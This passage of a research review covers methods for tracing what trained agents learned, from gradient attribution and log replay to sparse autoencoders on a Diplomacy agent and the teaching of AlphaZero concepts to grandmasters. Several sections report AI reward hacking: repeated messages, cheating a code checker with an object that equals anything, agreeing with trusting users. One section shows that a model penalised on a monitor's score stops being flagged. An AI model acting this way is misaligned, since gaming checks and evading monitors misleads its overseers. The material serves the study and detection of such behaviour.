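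The reason is the training algorithm, GRPO, which generates several responses to each prompt (four here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The gradient is zero if all four get the same reward and large if only one earns a bonus. The bonus therefore produced large gradients at exactly the steps that contained the cause, and any method sensitive to gradient size could find those steps.

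Finding the right steps is also easier than finding the right responses. This test used one gradient per step, shared by all the responses in that step. Among the early steps in which the model had learned something, every method scored within three percentage points of chance. A baseline modelled on Hu and colleagues' local approach found none of the causes across the whole run, because it used only recent data and the causes were in the first 200 steps. Hu and colleagues don't claim that their method reaches back that far, but an investigator who starts from a finished agent usually needs one that does.

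Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response. The original texts no longer existed, so this test used new responses from the checkpoint at step 100. Nautiyal scored each method by how often it ranked a response containing QZXBT above one without it from the same group, where guessing would score 0.5. By step 100 the model nearly always produced the word, so responses without it were unusual in other ways. Ranking responses by the probability the model assigned to their wording did at least as well as the gradient methods.

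After a correction for this, the gradient's direction scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three seeds, and its size scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. Size scored higher on the first and third seeds, and direction on the second. Generating new responses from the second seed's checkpoint lowered the score for direction from 0.62 to 0.53, which is no longer clearly better than guessing. A researcher with only one seed and one set of responses could have reported either success or failure.

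One result did hold on all three seeds. The gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone had a positive cosine similarity (0.23, 0.11 and 0.30) with a target built from places where the word occurred in real responses. When the target placed the word artificially at the start of a reply, the cosines were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. Attribution may therefore work better on the few words that carry a behaviour than on whole responses.

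Nautiyal's checklist for future studies has six items:

- Compare the method with a ranking by gradient size alone, which it has to beat.
- Before setting a pass mark, check how far above chance a perfect method could score with the available data.
- Use gradients that cover the whole network, and confirm that they include the weights involved in the behaviour. (An earlier version of the experiment recorded only the first 65,536 weights, which did not include those for the trigger word.)
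- Build the target from real occurrences of the behaviour, in context.
- Compare the method with a ranking by how probable the model finds each response, and correct for this.
- Repeat the test with several seeds and several sets of generated responses.

The experiment covers one small model and one artificial behaviour, and the problem with gradient size may be less severe in PPO, which doesn't compare responses within a group. The experiment therefore doesn't overturn the filtering results, but those results don't meet the checklist as evidence of where a behaviour came from. The planted word was also easy to find by searching the text. Attribution would be most useful for behaviours that can't be found that way, and the experiment didn't test any.

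### Replaying the whole log exactly

For some simple agents, an investigator can calculate the effect of removing an experience instead of estimating it. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, did this for an agent that learned to drive in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent used tabular Q-learning, which updates one entry in its table of values at a time:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

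Here s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions available there, and α is the step size. With the starting table and a log of every update, a program can repeat the arithmetic exactly while leaving out any updates the investigator chooses.

Irfan and colleagues focused on bad experiences, such as leaving the road, hitting something or failing to give way to a pedestrian. They replayed the log in three ways. The first replay left the log unchanged and reproduced the trained agent exactly. The second skipped the updates from bad experiences. The third kept those updates but removed the penalties, which separates the effect of the event from the effect of the penalty. The agent had trained in six stages, each starting from the table learned in the previous stage. For each comparison, they edited the log of one stage. The results table shows how many of 40 test drives reached the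 goal.

| Stage | Full log | Bad experiences skipped | Penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing the penalties did more damage than skipping the experiences. An unpunished mistake still earns the reward for moving forward, so the agent may come to prefer it. But skipping can also leave an action's value where it started. In a small cliff-walking game, the value of stepping over the edge stayed at 0 instead of falling to −109, and the agent kept stepping over until time ran out.

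The collapse on the full task is harder to interpret. Bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in that stage, and Irfan and colleagues did not test the effect of leaving out an equal number of ordinary updates. The agent's two best actions were also nearly tied in many of its choices there, with a typical gap of only 0.009, so almost any large edit might have changed those choices.

Irfan and colleagues also tested individual decisions. They took 47 decisions from shortly before one of the edited agents failed, where the trained agent would have acted differently. For each decision, they looked for the smallest group of bad experiences that would make the trained agent choose the failing action if the experiences, or just their penalties, were removed. They found such a group for 46 of the decisions, and the median group size was one.

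At one junction, for example, the trained agent steers left and brakes instead of driving straight on with the throttle open. In episode 435 of training, it had driven straight on in the same situation and left the road. With the full log, steering left and braking has an advantage of 6.14 in the table. The advantage is 0.48 without the penalty from episode 435 and −1.49 without the episode's whole update, in which case the agent drives straight on. The agent therefore learned to brake there in episode 435, with the penalty contributing 5.66 to the advantage and the rest of the update 1.97.

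Removing the same number of other bad experiences, chosen at random, never changed a decision. This is limited evidence, because most entries in a table have no bearing on any given decision. In 6 of the 26 cases where the comparison was possible, removing ordinary experiences of the same action also changed the choice, so bad experiences are not always the whole explanation. In a further test, the trained agent took over from a failing one at the decision in question. It reached the goal in 3 of 9 drives, and in none when the explaining experiences were missing from its log.

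Exact replay suits agents that distinguish a limited number of situations and whose every update is on record. The cleaning robot that Hilpert and colleagues showed viewers learned by the same method, so replaying its log could have shown what taught it to avoid an obstacle. But the calculation is exact only for Rege's replay question. An agent that had never left the road in episode 435 might have explored differently and left it in episode 440. Irfan and colleagues expect to need approximate scores again for neural networks. Researchers could first test the approximation on agents with tables, where they can compare it with the exact answers.

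## Reading the training transcripts of language-model agents

The transcript of a game played by a language-model agent can contain the agent's reasoning, its messages to other players, its private notes and every command it gave. When Sequeira and colleagues described their StarCraft agent, they could use only the 51 features they had chosen to record. Researchers can search a transcript for behaviours that nobody listed in advance, but the amount of text makes this difficult. SySLLM summarised 50 short episodes from a finished agent, whereas a training run can produce thousands of long ones, and researchers want to find what changed during the run.

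### A training run in Diplomacy

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent learning Full-Press Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for territory and negotiate in writing, and a player can gain by breaking a promise. The agent was Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open language model, playing as France. It had commands to send messages, give orders to its armies and fleets, write in a diary and end the current phase.

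The agent earned 1 point for gaining a supply centre (a territory that counts towards winning) and lost 1 for losing one. It also got 0.2 points for each centre above its starting number and 0.02 for each message it sent during movement phases. It received small penalties for badly formed commands and for messages sent in other phases.

Yan and colleagues trained the agent in two runs of 25 steps each, with 128 games per step, which produced 6,400 trajectories. At roughly 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per game, this comes to about 320 million tokens. The agent improved in only one run. Most of the analysis used 900 games from that run, 36 from each step.

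### Sparse autoencoders and a second model

To find recurring behaviours in the text, Yan and colleagues had another language model, Gemma 3 27B, read it, and they recorded Gemma's activations. These are hard to interpret number by number. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites them as a combination of a few items from a very large set. In its simplest form, it computes

z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

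x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the list of activations for one token, z is a much longer list of numbers called features, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the features. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the size of the features:

Σ (x − x̂)² + λ Σ z

The penalty keeps most features at zero for any one token. Suppose x is (3, 4), and features A, B and C stand for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild x exactly from 3 units of A and 4 of B, with a penalty of 7λ, or from 5 units of C, with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours C alone. If C is active mainly on words such as "emperor" and "crown", a researcher can label it "royal titles". A sparse autoencoder can have more features than inputs, as *Position* (2025) explains, whereas many autoencoders compress their input. The one for Gemma has about 262,000 features for 5,376 activations.

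The model that reads the text need not have written it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) hid ten texts with odd pairings, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their autoencoder recovered the pairings, while a language model that read the whole collection found them in some shuffled orders but not others. For a related task, describing how two sets of texts differ, using language models alone cost two to eight times as much as using the autoencoder. The method also found a trigger condition in Tulu-3, another open model, which had learned from its training data to write "I hope it is correct" in response to maths prompts in a certain format.

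This kind of analysis needs only black-box access to the agent, but the features show how Gemma represents the text, which may differ from what Qwen computed when writing the text.

### From features to hypotheses

For each feature, Yan and colleagues measured how active it was in the agent's own words in each game, for example by adding up its values, and calculated how closely this activity correlated with the training step. They used a language model to read passages where the most promising features were active, describe what the passages had in common and rate how much each feature revealed about the agent. They dropped features with low ratings and used a language model to group the rest into hypotheses about what changed during training.

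Grouping features helped because single features were often too narrow to be informative. One group of four features, which responded to Napoleon, empires and royal titles, showed that the agent increasingly wrote to its rivals as an emperor would. The features for "empire" and "royal titles" rose sharply at step 13, which gives an approximate date for the habit. Counts of related keywords followed the features closely, so the rise was not just an artifact of how Gemma processed the text.

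The researchers also produced hypotheses from summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each game in about 10,000 tokens, then combined the 36 summaries from each step into one. Claude Opus 4.5 generated 14 hypotheses from these combined summaries. The summaries captured plans that spanned a whole game, such as a growing focus on attacking Germany. The autoencoder detected habits of wording that the summaries missed, such as issuing ultimatums, switching languages and breaking off to correct a mistake.

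### Experts, judges and volunteers

Yan and colleagues tested the hypotheses in three ways. First, three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 of the hypotheses without knowing which method had produced each one. Second, language-model judges read two 250-token passages, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and tried to pick the later one with and without a hypothesis as a hint. A hypothesis passed if the hint raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Third, 32 volunteers did a similar task.

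| Source of hypotheses | Experts who found them helpful | Significant with language-model judges | Raised volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped features | 85% | 26 of 29 (90%) | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 63% | 9 of 20 (45%) | Not tested |
| Summaries | 90% | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 6 |

The experts rated the summaries most helpful, but the summaries did worst in both of the other tests. This is probably partly because the passages were 250 tokens long, which is enough to show an ultimatum but rarely a plan that takes several years of game time.

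The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers chose passages in a way that made the test easier. For a behaviour that increased, they took the later passage from a place where the feature was highly active and picked the earlier one at random. A judge who knows that royal titles became more common, and sees one passage full of them, can easily tell that it is the later one. The test therefore mainly measures whether a description helps a reader recognise the behaviour. When both passages were random, the average gain from features was 7.0 percentage points instead of 8.0. This suggests that the hints carry some information, but the average doesn't show how many hypotheses would still pass.

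The test of the summaries may also have been less sensitive. One of their hypotheses, that the agent proposed pacts to powers it was planning to attack, raised accuracy by 26.7 points with a p-value of 0.653. The stated sample of 50 pairs of passages could not produce both numbers, so the real sample was probably much smaller.

Without a hint, volunteers were right 48% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The hint that the agent increasingly divided the map into "my" and "your" territory raised this to 100%, and the one about Germany raised it to 89%. The hint that the agent had less and less trouble submitting orders lowered it to zero. All three hints about a declining behaviour reduced accuracy, so some volunteers may have misread the direction of the change. In other cases, neither passage contained the behaviour.

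These percentages are rough because there were only about eight answers with each hint. If hypotheses from summaries were as useful as those from grouped features, the summaries would still have at most one success about one time in eight by chance. The experts' ratings are still a poor guide to which hypotheses help other people. All the passages came from one successful run, so none of the tests shows that a second agent would also adopt Napoleon's manner.

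### When the two runs parted

Yan and colleagues also compared the failed run with the good one. At each training step, they fitted a classifier that used 20 features to tell which run a game came from. They measured its success by the AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random game from the good run than to a random game from the failed run. Guessing gives 0.5. The two runs earned similar rewards until step 9, but the AUC had already reached 0.8 at step 6, and it was nearly perfect after step 9.

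Most of the difference came from one feature, which was active when the agent correctly used the command that ends a phase. The feature became more common from step 6 in the good run but hardly changed in the bad run. The features therefore showed a newly learned skill three steps before the reward did.

This is not quite an early warning, because the classifier needs games from both runs and would also separate two equally successful agents with different habits. An engineer who had only the bad run would have seen a flat line at step 6, with no reason to expect a rise. The comparison also uses only one run of each kind, and Deng and colleagues found that the timing of a behaviour can vary considerably between runs of the same recipe. Yan and colleagues did not test whether the missing skill caused the bad run to stall. Teaching that agent the skill, for example through its instructions,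 would test this directly.

Once someone knows that the command matters, they can find when the agent learned to use it by counting its uses in the transcripts, without an autoencoder. The autoencoder helps identify which of many things to count.

### Duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries

The features also revealed reward hacking. In the good run, the agent increasingly sent the same message more than once, which makes sense because 50 messages earned as much reward as capturing a supply centre. But it also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A text search confirmed both trends.

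Yan and colleagues conclude that reward hacking can spread to similar actions that bring no reward. GRPO, the training algorithm, reinforces every action in a game that scores above average, so repetition could spread to the diary if games with many repeated messages also had many repeated diary entries. But the evidence is a correlation within one training run. Training new agents without the message bonus would show whether the diary habit depends on it. Looking only for actions that raise the reward would have missed the diary entries.

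### Ten behaviours in a prompt

If the extracted behaviours help an agent win, an untrained agent should play better when it receives them as advice. Yan and colleagues tested this with the original Qwen3 model, again as France. Its average score rose from 38.20 with its normal instructions to 43.65 with ten behaviours added to them, an improvement of 14.2%.

They describe ten games in each condition and report a t-statistic of 2.91, with p = 0.006. The reported spreads are 8.06 with the advice and 2.24 without it. If these are standard deviations, then for n games in each condition

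t = (43.65 − 38.20) / √((8.06² + 2.24²) / n)

With ten games in each condition, the result is borderline: t = 2.06 and p is about 0.05, or about 0.065 in a version of the test that allows for the unequal spreads. With twenty games in each condition, t = 2.91 and p = 0.006, as reported. Either there were 40 games in all, or the calculation used the wrong number. The appendix reproduces the added advice but does not give the number of games, so it is unclear which is right.

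The appendix shows that the advice included three sample passages for each behaviour, so the agent could have improved by imitating the samples. Two of the ten behaviours, a focus on Germany and bold opening moves, closely resemble hypotheses from the summaries, although the paper attributes all ten to grouped features. None of the ten behaviours concerns the command that separated the good run from the bad one.

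The test therefore offers tentative evidence that the advice as a whole helps, but it can't show which behaviours matter or whether they explain the trained agent's success. Advice of the same length with passages from early in training would have made a better comparison than no advice.

### Signs of reward hacking in the agent's own activations

Researchers with access to an agent's internals can look for signs of a behaviour before it appears in the text. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B solving programming problems. The model could cheat by exploiting flaws in the program that checked its answers, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to anything compared with it.

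The original model almost never cheated, so the researchers had another model write examples of cheating, of considering cheating but deciding against it, and of honest work. They fed these examples to the original model and trained a monitor on the resulting activations. The monitor condenses the activations so far into a short list of numbers and is trained to predict the next list from it. One of the numbers indicates cheating.

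After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the model cheated often. The unchanged monitor distinguished cheating tokens from others with an AUC of 0.995. This test left out passages in which the model merely considered cheating, which are probably the hardest to classify. When classifying whole responses, the monitor caught every one in which the model cheated and wrongly flagged 14 others. In ten of those, a language model had also marked passages related to cheating.

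Another version of the monitor, trained without labels for cheating, showed that the model's activations moved, on average, towards patterns associated with cheating before the first token labelled as cheating. But the labels began only where the model committed to an exploit. It may already have been discussing the idea in its written reasoning, where a careful reader could have noticed it too.

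Intervening on the model's activations provides stronger evidence that the monitor tracks something the model uses. Adjusting the activations to lower the monitor's score while the model worked on 64 problems reduced cheating from 37.5% of responses to zero. The model still solved all 12 problems it had solved honestly before, and two more, though it left more problems unanswered. Raising the score increased cheating.

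The signal of reward hacking seems to peak at different points in a response depending on the model. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three small models on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. They trained sparse autoencoders and simple classifiers on versions fine-tuned with either no hacking examples or only hacking examples, then applied them to the versions fine-tuned on mixtures. In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then declined. In Qwen, it rose towards the end. In Falcon, the pattern depended on the mixture.

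The monitor agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. On the mixtures, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. However, the classifiers learned to identify which version of a model had produced the activations, not which tokens were part of a hack. A high early signal in Llama could therefore partly reflect how the fine-tuned version starts any answer.

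Both studies identify when the behaviour occurs within a response, not when the model learned it during training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) followed activations throughout reinforcement learning and found that a direction associated with shortcuts tracked reward hacking more closely than the two other concepts it examined. Hacking followed a three-phase pattern in which it retreated and then rebounded, and the rebound depended strongly on how scarce legitimate reward was during the retreat. A researcher who stopped checking during the retreat could wrongly conclude that the behaviour had disappeared.

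Using such a signal in training can also make it stop working. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained some models with a direct penalty on the monitor's score. By step 720, the original monitor no longer flagged known cheating responses when these models processed them. When the researchers instead used the monitor to adjust the reward, it still flagged nearly all of those responses, and cheating stayed rare.

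### Putting exploits into readable words

Researchers can keep a model's weights fixed and optimize its prompt, instead of trying to interpret what reinforcement learning did to the weights. Anything the system learns this way must be in the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, did this with an existing method called GEPA. One language model attempts a batch of tasks with the current prompt. A second, stronger model reads the attempts and their rewards, then writes a revised prompt. If the revised prompt gets a higher reward on the same batch, it joins a pool of candidates for further revision.

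They used three tasks with flawed rewards:

- In a multiple-choice test, half of the questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the reward went to the hinted answer.
- In conversations about delusional ideas, the model earned reward for agreeing with users who trusted AI, but not with sceptical ones.
- In a word game, the model had to criticise its own answer, but honest criticism could lower its score from the judge.

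For comparison, they trained the same model on these tasks with reinforcement learning. For responses that exploited the flaw, they checked whether the optimised prompt, or the trained model's written reasoning, stated the exploit. Among models that cheated often, the prompts stated it more consistently than the reasoning did in all three tasks. For example, a trained model might agree with trusting users without writing that their trust was the reason, whereas the prompts usually stated the rule.

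The researchers chose exploits simple enough for the model to carry out without written reasoning. They do not expect prompts to have the same advantage for complex exploits, which a model often has to work out in words. In most of the runs, they also told the second model to look for exploits, although a further check suggests that prompts keep their advantage without that instruction.

Deleting the lines that described an exploit reduced cheating and raised the reward for what the researchers wanted, so those lines had influenced the behaviour. Long prompts also contain instructions that make no difference, and the researchers could often remove many of them without lowering the reward.

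To interpret a trained agent, Biddulph and Carroll showed its responses and rewards to the model that writes the prompts. The result is a copy of the agent's policy in ordinary language. GEPA keeps prompts that earn more reward rather than those that best match the agent, so a prompt, like a decision tree that plays well, may not reflect the agent's own strategy. In two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched the reward from reinforcement learning, so the prompts may also leave out part of what the agent learned.

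A prompt also need not mention what the model already does. In an early version of the word game, the model rarely criticised itself whatever its instructions, and the optimised prompts did not tell it to avoid criticism. An investigator who read only the prompts would have missed the exploit.

GEPA needs to run new attempts, but *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) describes a method that works from a fixed archive. A coding agent reads the recorded trajectories and their rewards, then writes a better prompt. This would suit transcripts such as those from Diplomacy. Neither method shows when an agent learned a strategy. GEPA makes a few large changes to a prompt, while reinforcement learning makes many small changes to weights, so exploits may appear in the prompt in a different order than the trained agent learned them.

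## Experiments that teach machine-found strategies to people

Yan and colleagues tested the behaviours they had extracted by giving them to an untrained model as advice. People are harder to test because they have their own habits, and they may follow a rule without understanding it, or understand it and decide not to follow it. Records of professional Go suggest that players have learned from machines, but only an experiment can compare people who had a machine's help with similar people who did not. Three studies have tried to teach people machine-found strategies directly, using chess puzzles, a planning game and a game about routes through a network.

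### Finding a chess concept without a name

McGrath and colleagues' AlphaZero probes could find only concepts that somebody had already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that nobody had yet defined. They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, with one weight for each activation in a layer. Since they had no labels, they fitted the weights using the choices of AlphaZero's search program.

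Before each move, the search explores many possible continuations, prefers one and rejects the others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference. If so, the concept should be at least as strong in each position of the preferred line as in the matching position of a rejected one. They therefore looked for the weights that

minimise Σ |vᵢ|, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

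Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the lists of activations at step t of the preferred and rejected lines. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. As in the probes, minimising the sum drives most of the weights to zero. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall.

As printed, the formula can be solved by setting every weight to zero, so a working version needs a further requirement, such as a minimum gap between the two sides. For example, a layer might have two activations and a minimum gap of 1. If the activations are (3, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3) in the rejected one, the smallest solution is v = (0, −0.5), which attributes the choice to a low second activation. That solution fails for a second pair in which (4, 2) is preferred to (3, 1), and the smallest solution for both pairs is v = (1,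 0). Extra comparisons can thus rule out accidental explanations. Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves, and ignored pairs that the search had rated about equally.

The researchers searched for concepts only in positions where two versions of AlphaZero from different points in training, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, which are less likely to be basic.

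*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, checked the method on known concepts. In one late layer, the inequalities held in 99% of test cases for concepts about which pieces were on the board, but in only 76% for the concepts in Stockfish's scoring rules. Pushing the activations towards a known strategic concept also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme. This is evidence that the network uses those concepts, but it doesn't show that it uses the new ones.

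### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Many of the resulting concepts were familiar or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept from examples. For each concept, they collected positions whose preferred and rejected lines satisfied the same inequalities. The student was the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that agreed with the final network's first choice in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions to match the final network's move probabilities, then measured its agreement with that network on the rest.

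Students trained on examples of the concept improved much more than comparison students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the students trained on the concept reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. They also improved more on random positions than the comparison students did, so part of the benefit was not specific to the concept. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

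The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations in 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. The activations from AlphaZero's games varied in slightly more independent directions (8,269 against 7,857 in the late layer), which hints that those games contain something extra. For each concept, they then tried to rebuild v from a limited number of directions taken from each set:

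novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

They kept a concept only if this number was positive regardless of how many directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

A concept counts as "new" here if it fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, with both sets of games represented by AlphaZero's network. An idea that grandmasters know but rarely play could therefore count as new. The network also trained on AlphaZero's games, so it may represent them in more detail even where the ideas are familiar. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may closely resemble known ones and differ only in the positions where it applies.

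### The queen retreat to c1

In one puzzle that illustrates such a concept, White's queen and rooks put pressure on the weakened black king on f8. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook (Rxh5) and continue the attack on that side. The grandmaster given the puzzle chose this move and thought it was White's only way to equalise. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, which takes the queen away from the attack and prepares to regroup on the other side of the board.

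The main line from AlphaZero's search shows the purpose:

| Moves | What they do |
|---|---|
| 37. Qc1 Kg7 38. Re1 Qe5 39. Rc2 Rb4 | White lines up the queen and a rook on the c-file and puts the other rook on the e-file. |
| 40. Ba4 Qd6 | The bishop attacks c6, and Black's queen defends it. |
| 41. a3 Rd4 | A pawn drives Black's rook away from b4. |
| 42. e5 Qd5 | Another pawn drives the queen away from d6. |
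| 43. Bxc6 Qxc6 | White gives up the bishop to bring the queen to c6. |
| 44. Nb3 | The knight leaves c5 and attacks the rook on d4. It also opens the c-file, so White's rook attacks the queen. |

Black can't easily save both pieces, and the search rated the final position as better for White. If Black answers Qc1 with 37…Qe5, White plays 38. Qc4 and soon captures on c6 with the queen. Both lines depend on pressure against c6, which the attack on the king would not have created.

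A strong player can follow every move in the table but may find it hard to consider Qc1 at all, because it gives up pressure on the king for a plan that takes seven more moves. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, and they warn that any such label oversimplifies it. Their method produces a list of weights and a set of example positions but no description, so a player has to work out what the examples have in common.

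### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues gave such examples to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The acknowledgements of the 2023 version list Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the results are anonymous. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's play as a co-author of the probing study.

Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they solved about four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts, again without help. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

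| Grandmaster | Before seeing the examples | After seeing the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Most of that gain came from the first two players, and the fourth improved by only one puzzle. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

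Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts and fell for two, and with whole-number changes in that pattern, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. At 0.32 the gain would still be significant (p is about 0.02), but a wider spread of changes would weaken the result. A test that counts only the direction of each change gives p = 0.11. These calculations also treat the 13 concepts as independent, although the results come from only four people.

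Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, so there is no reason to expect the later ones to be easier. But with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, they could have been easier by chance. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and say that firm conclusions would need a larger study.

The grandmasters had no control group, and adding more puzzles would not easily fix that. They may have learned only that the answers tended to be complicated and counterintuitive. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they argue that players at this level look for such moves anyway. Some of the grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions before trying the new puzzles, which would have provided a suitable control, as the student networks had. The students' improvement on random positions suggests that good examples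 can teach more than the concept they illustrate.

### Whether a matching move shows understanding

A player can match AlphaZero's move without understanding the plan. In one puzzle from the 2023 version, White is a pawn down and AlphaZero starts a kingside advance with g4. The grandmaster found g4 before any teaching but missed an important queen move later in the plan. On a new puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move. Only the first answer counted as correct, but it is doubtful that the grandmaster understood the concept in either puzzle.

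A player can also understand AlphaZero's idea but choose another move. In the third phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but decided against it, which counted as a wrong answer. In another puzzle, AlphaZero forced a draw at once. The grandmaster objected that other moves also drew but gave a human opponent more chances to go wrong. AlphaZero's training assumes an equally strong opponent, so its move isn't always the best one against a person.

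Some puzzles may not have had a single best answer. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero moved its rook to d1, while the grandmaster wanted to put the rook or the king on e1. Schut and colleagues call this puzzle uninstructive because White had many other viable moves.

In their most convincing example, AlphaZero plays its bishop to g5 in an opening position, provokes Black into moving a pawn to h6, and only then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which lets White sacrifice the queen later. If the pawn has not moved, the same sacrifice loses. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster explained why provoking the pawn move was useful. The grandmaster's score on the concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

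A stricter test would include pairs of similar positions among the new puzzles, one where the plan works and one where it fails. A player who had only learned to prefer surprising moves would get the second position in each pair wrong. Matching AlphaZero's move in both would be better evidence that the player knew when the concept applies.

### Planning as a sequence of decisions

In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) taught people explicit rules instead. Their method, AI-Interpret, turns a policy into a short logical formula, which they then rewrote as a flowchart.

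In their game, a monkey climbs a tree with 12 hidden rewards. It can start in three directions, and each splits in two at the third step, giving six possible paths. Before the monkey moves, the player can click on any position to reveal its reward for $1 in game money. The hard part is deciding which rewards to reveal and when to stop.

Skirzyński and colleagues treat this as a decision problem in its own right. The state is what the player knows so far, and each action is either a click or a decision to stop. Every click has a reward of −1. Stopping has a reward equal to the expected value of the best path:

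score = expected value of the best path − number of clicks

Unrevealed rewards average zero, so if the third click reveals a 48 and the other two revealed rewards are not on that path, the player can stop with an expected score of 48 − 3 = 45.

Dynamic programming found the best policy for each of the game's three versions. It calculates the value of every decision instead of learning by trial and error, so these strategies did not come from a trained agent. AI-Interpret can also describe policies from reinforcement learning because it works from recorded decisions.

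### Compressing a policy into a flowchart

For each version, the researchers recorded 64 runs of the best policy. They described every decision with a vocabulary of 14,206 true-or-false statements, such as whether a position was on the highest level among those still hidden. AI-Interpret then groups similar decisions and looks for a formula that allows the clicks the policy made and excludes worse ones. The formula is a set of alternatives, each made up of conditions that must all hold:

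(A and B) or (C and D)

In these experiments, each alternative in the formula could have at most five conditions, and the formula had to earn at least 70% of the best policy's reward. If no formula meets the requirements, AI-Interpret drops the group of decisions that is hardest to describe and tries again. The method it extends has to describe all the decisions at once. In tests on 12 problems, that method found a formula in fewer than a third of its runs, while AI-Interpret found one in all 120 of its runs.

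AI-Interpret's formula describes a simple strategy that plays well, but it may leave out much of what the original policy does. In those tests, it used only 59% of the recorded decisions on average.

The researchers translated the formulas into questions by hand and revised the wording after pilot experiments. The flowcharts gave the following advice:

| Version | Largest rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Advice | Average score of the advice | Average score of the best policy |
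|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 4, 8, 48 | Reveal third-step rewards until a 48 appears, then stop. | 39.17 | 39.97 |
| Decreasing | 48, 8, 4 | Reveal all three first-step rewards, then stop. | 28.47 | 30.14 |
| Constant | 10, 10, 10 | Reveal first- and second-step rewards on the most promising path until a 10 appears, then reveal the two third-step rewards above it. Stop if the best path includes the 10; otherwise, continue. | 7.03 | 9.33 |

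The second score follows from the first-step rewards. Each is equally likely to be −48, −24, 24 or 48, so the best of three averages 31.5, and three clicks reduce this to 28.5. The advice for the constant version is the longest and the least effective, earning about 75% of the best policy's score.

### Flowcharts against feedback

In three experiments, Skirzyński and colleagues compared people who had a flowchart with people who had no aid. In the fourth, the comparison group received feedback after each round on whether their first move was on the best path and, if not, which way they should have gone. Worse choices also led to longer waits. "Agreement" is the share of a player's clicks that followed the flowchart's strategy, with a deduction for clicking too little. All figures are medians.

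| Experiment | People analysed | Agreement without flowchart | Agreement with flowchart | Score without flowchart | Score with flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing, no aid | 157 | 46.6% | 74.1% | 33.25 | 36.80 |
| Decreasing, no aid | 146 | 44.7% | 65.7% | 22.85 | 24.45 |
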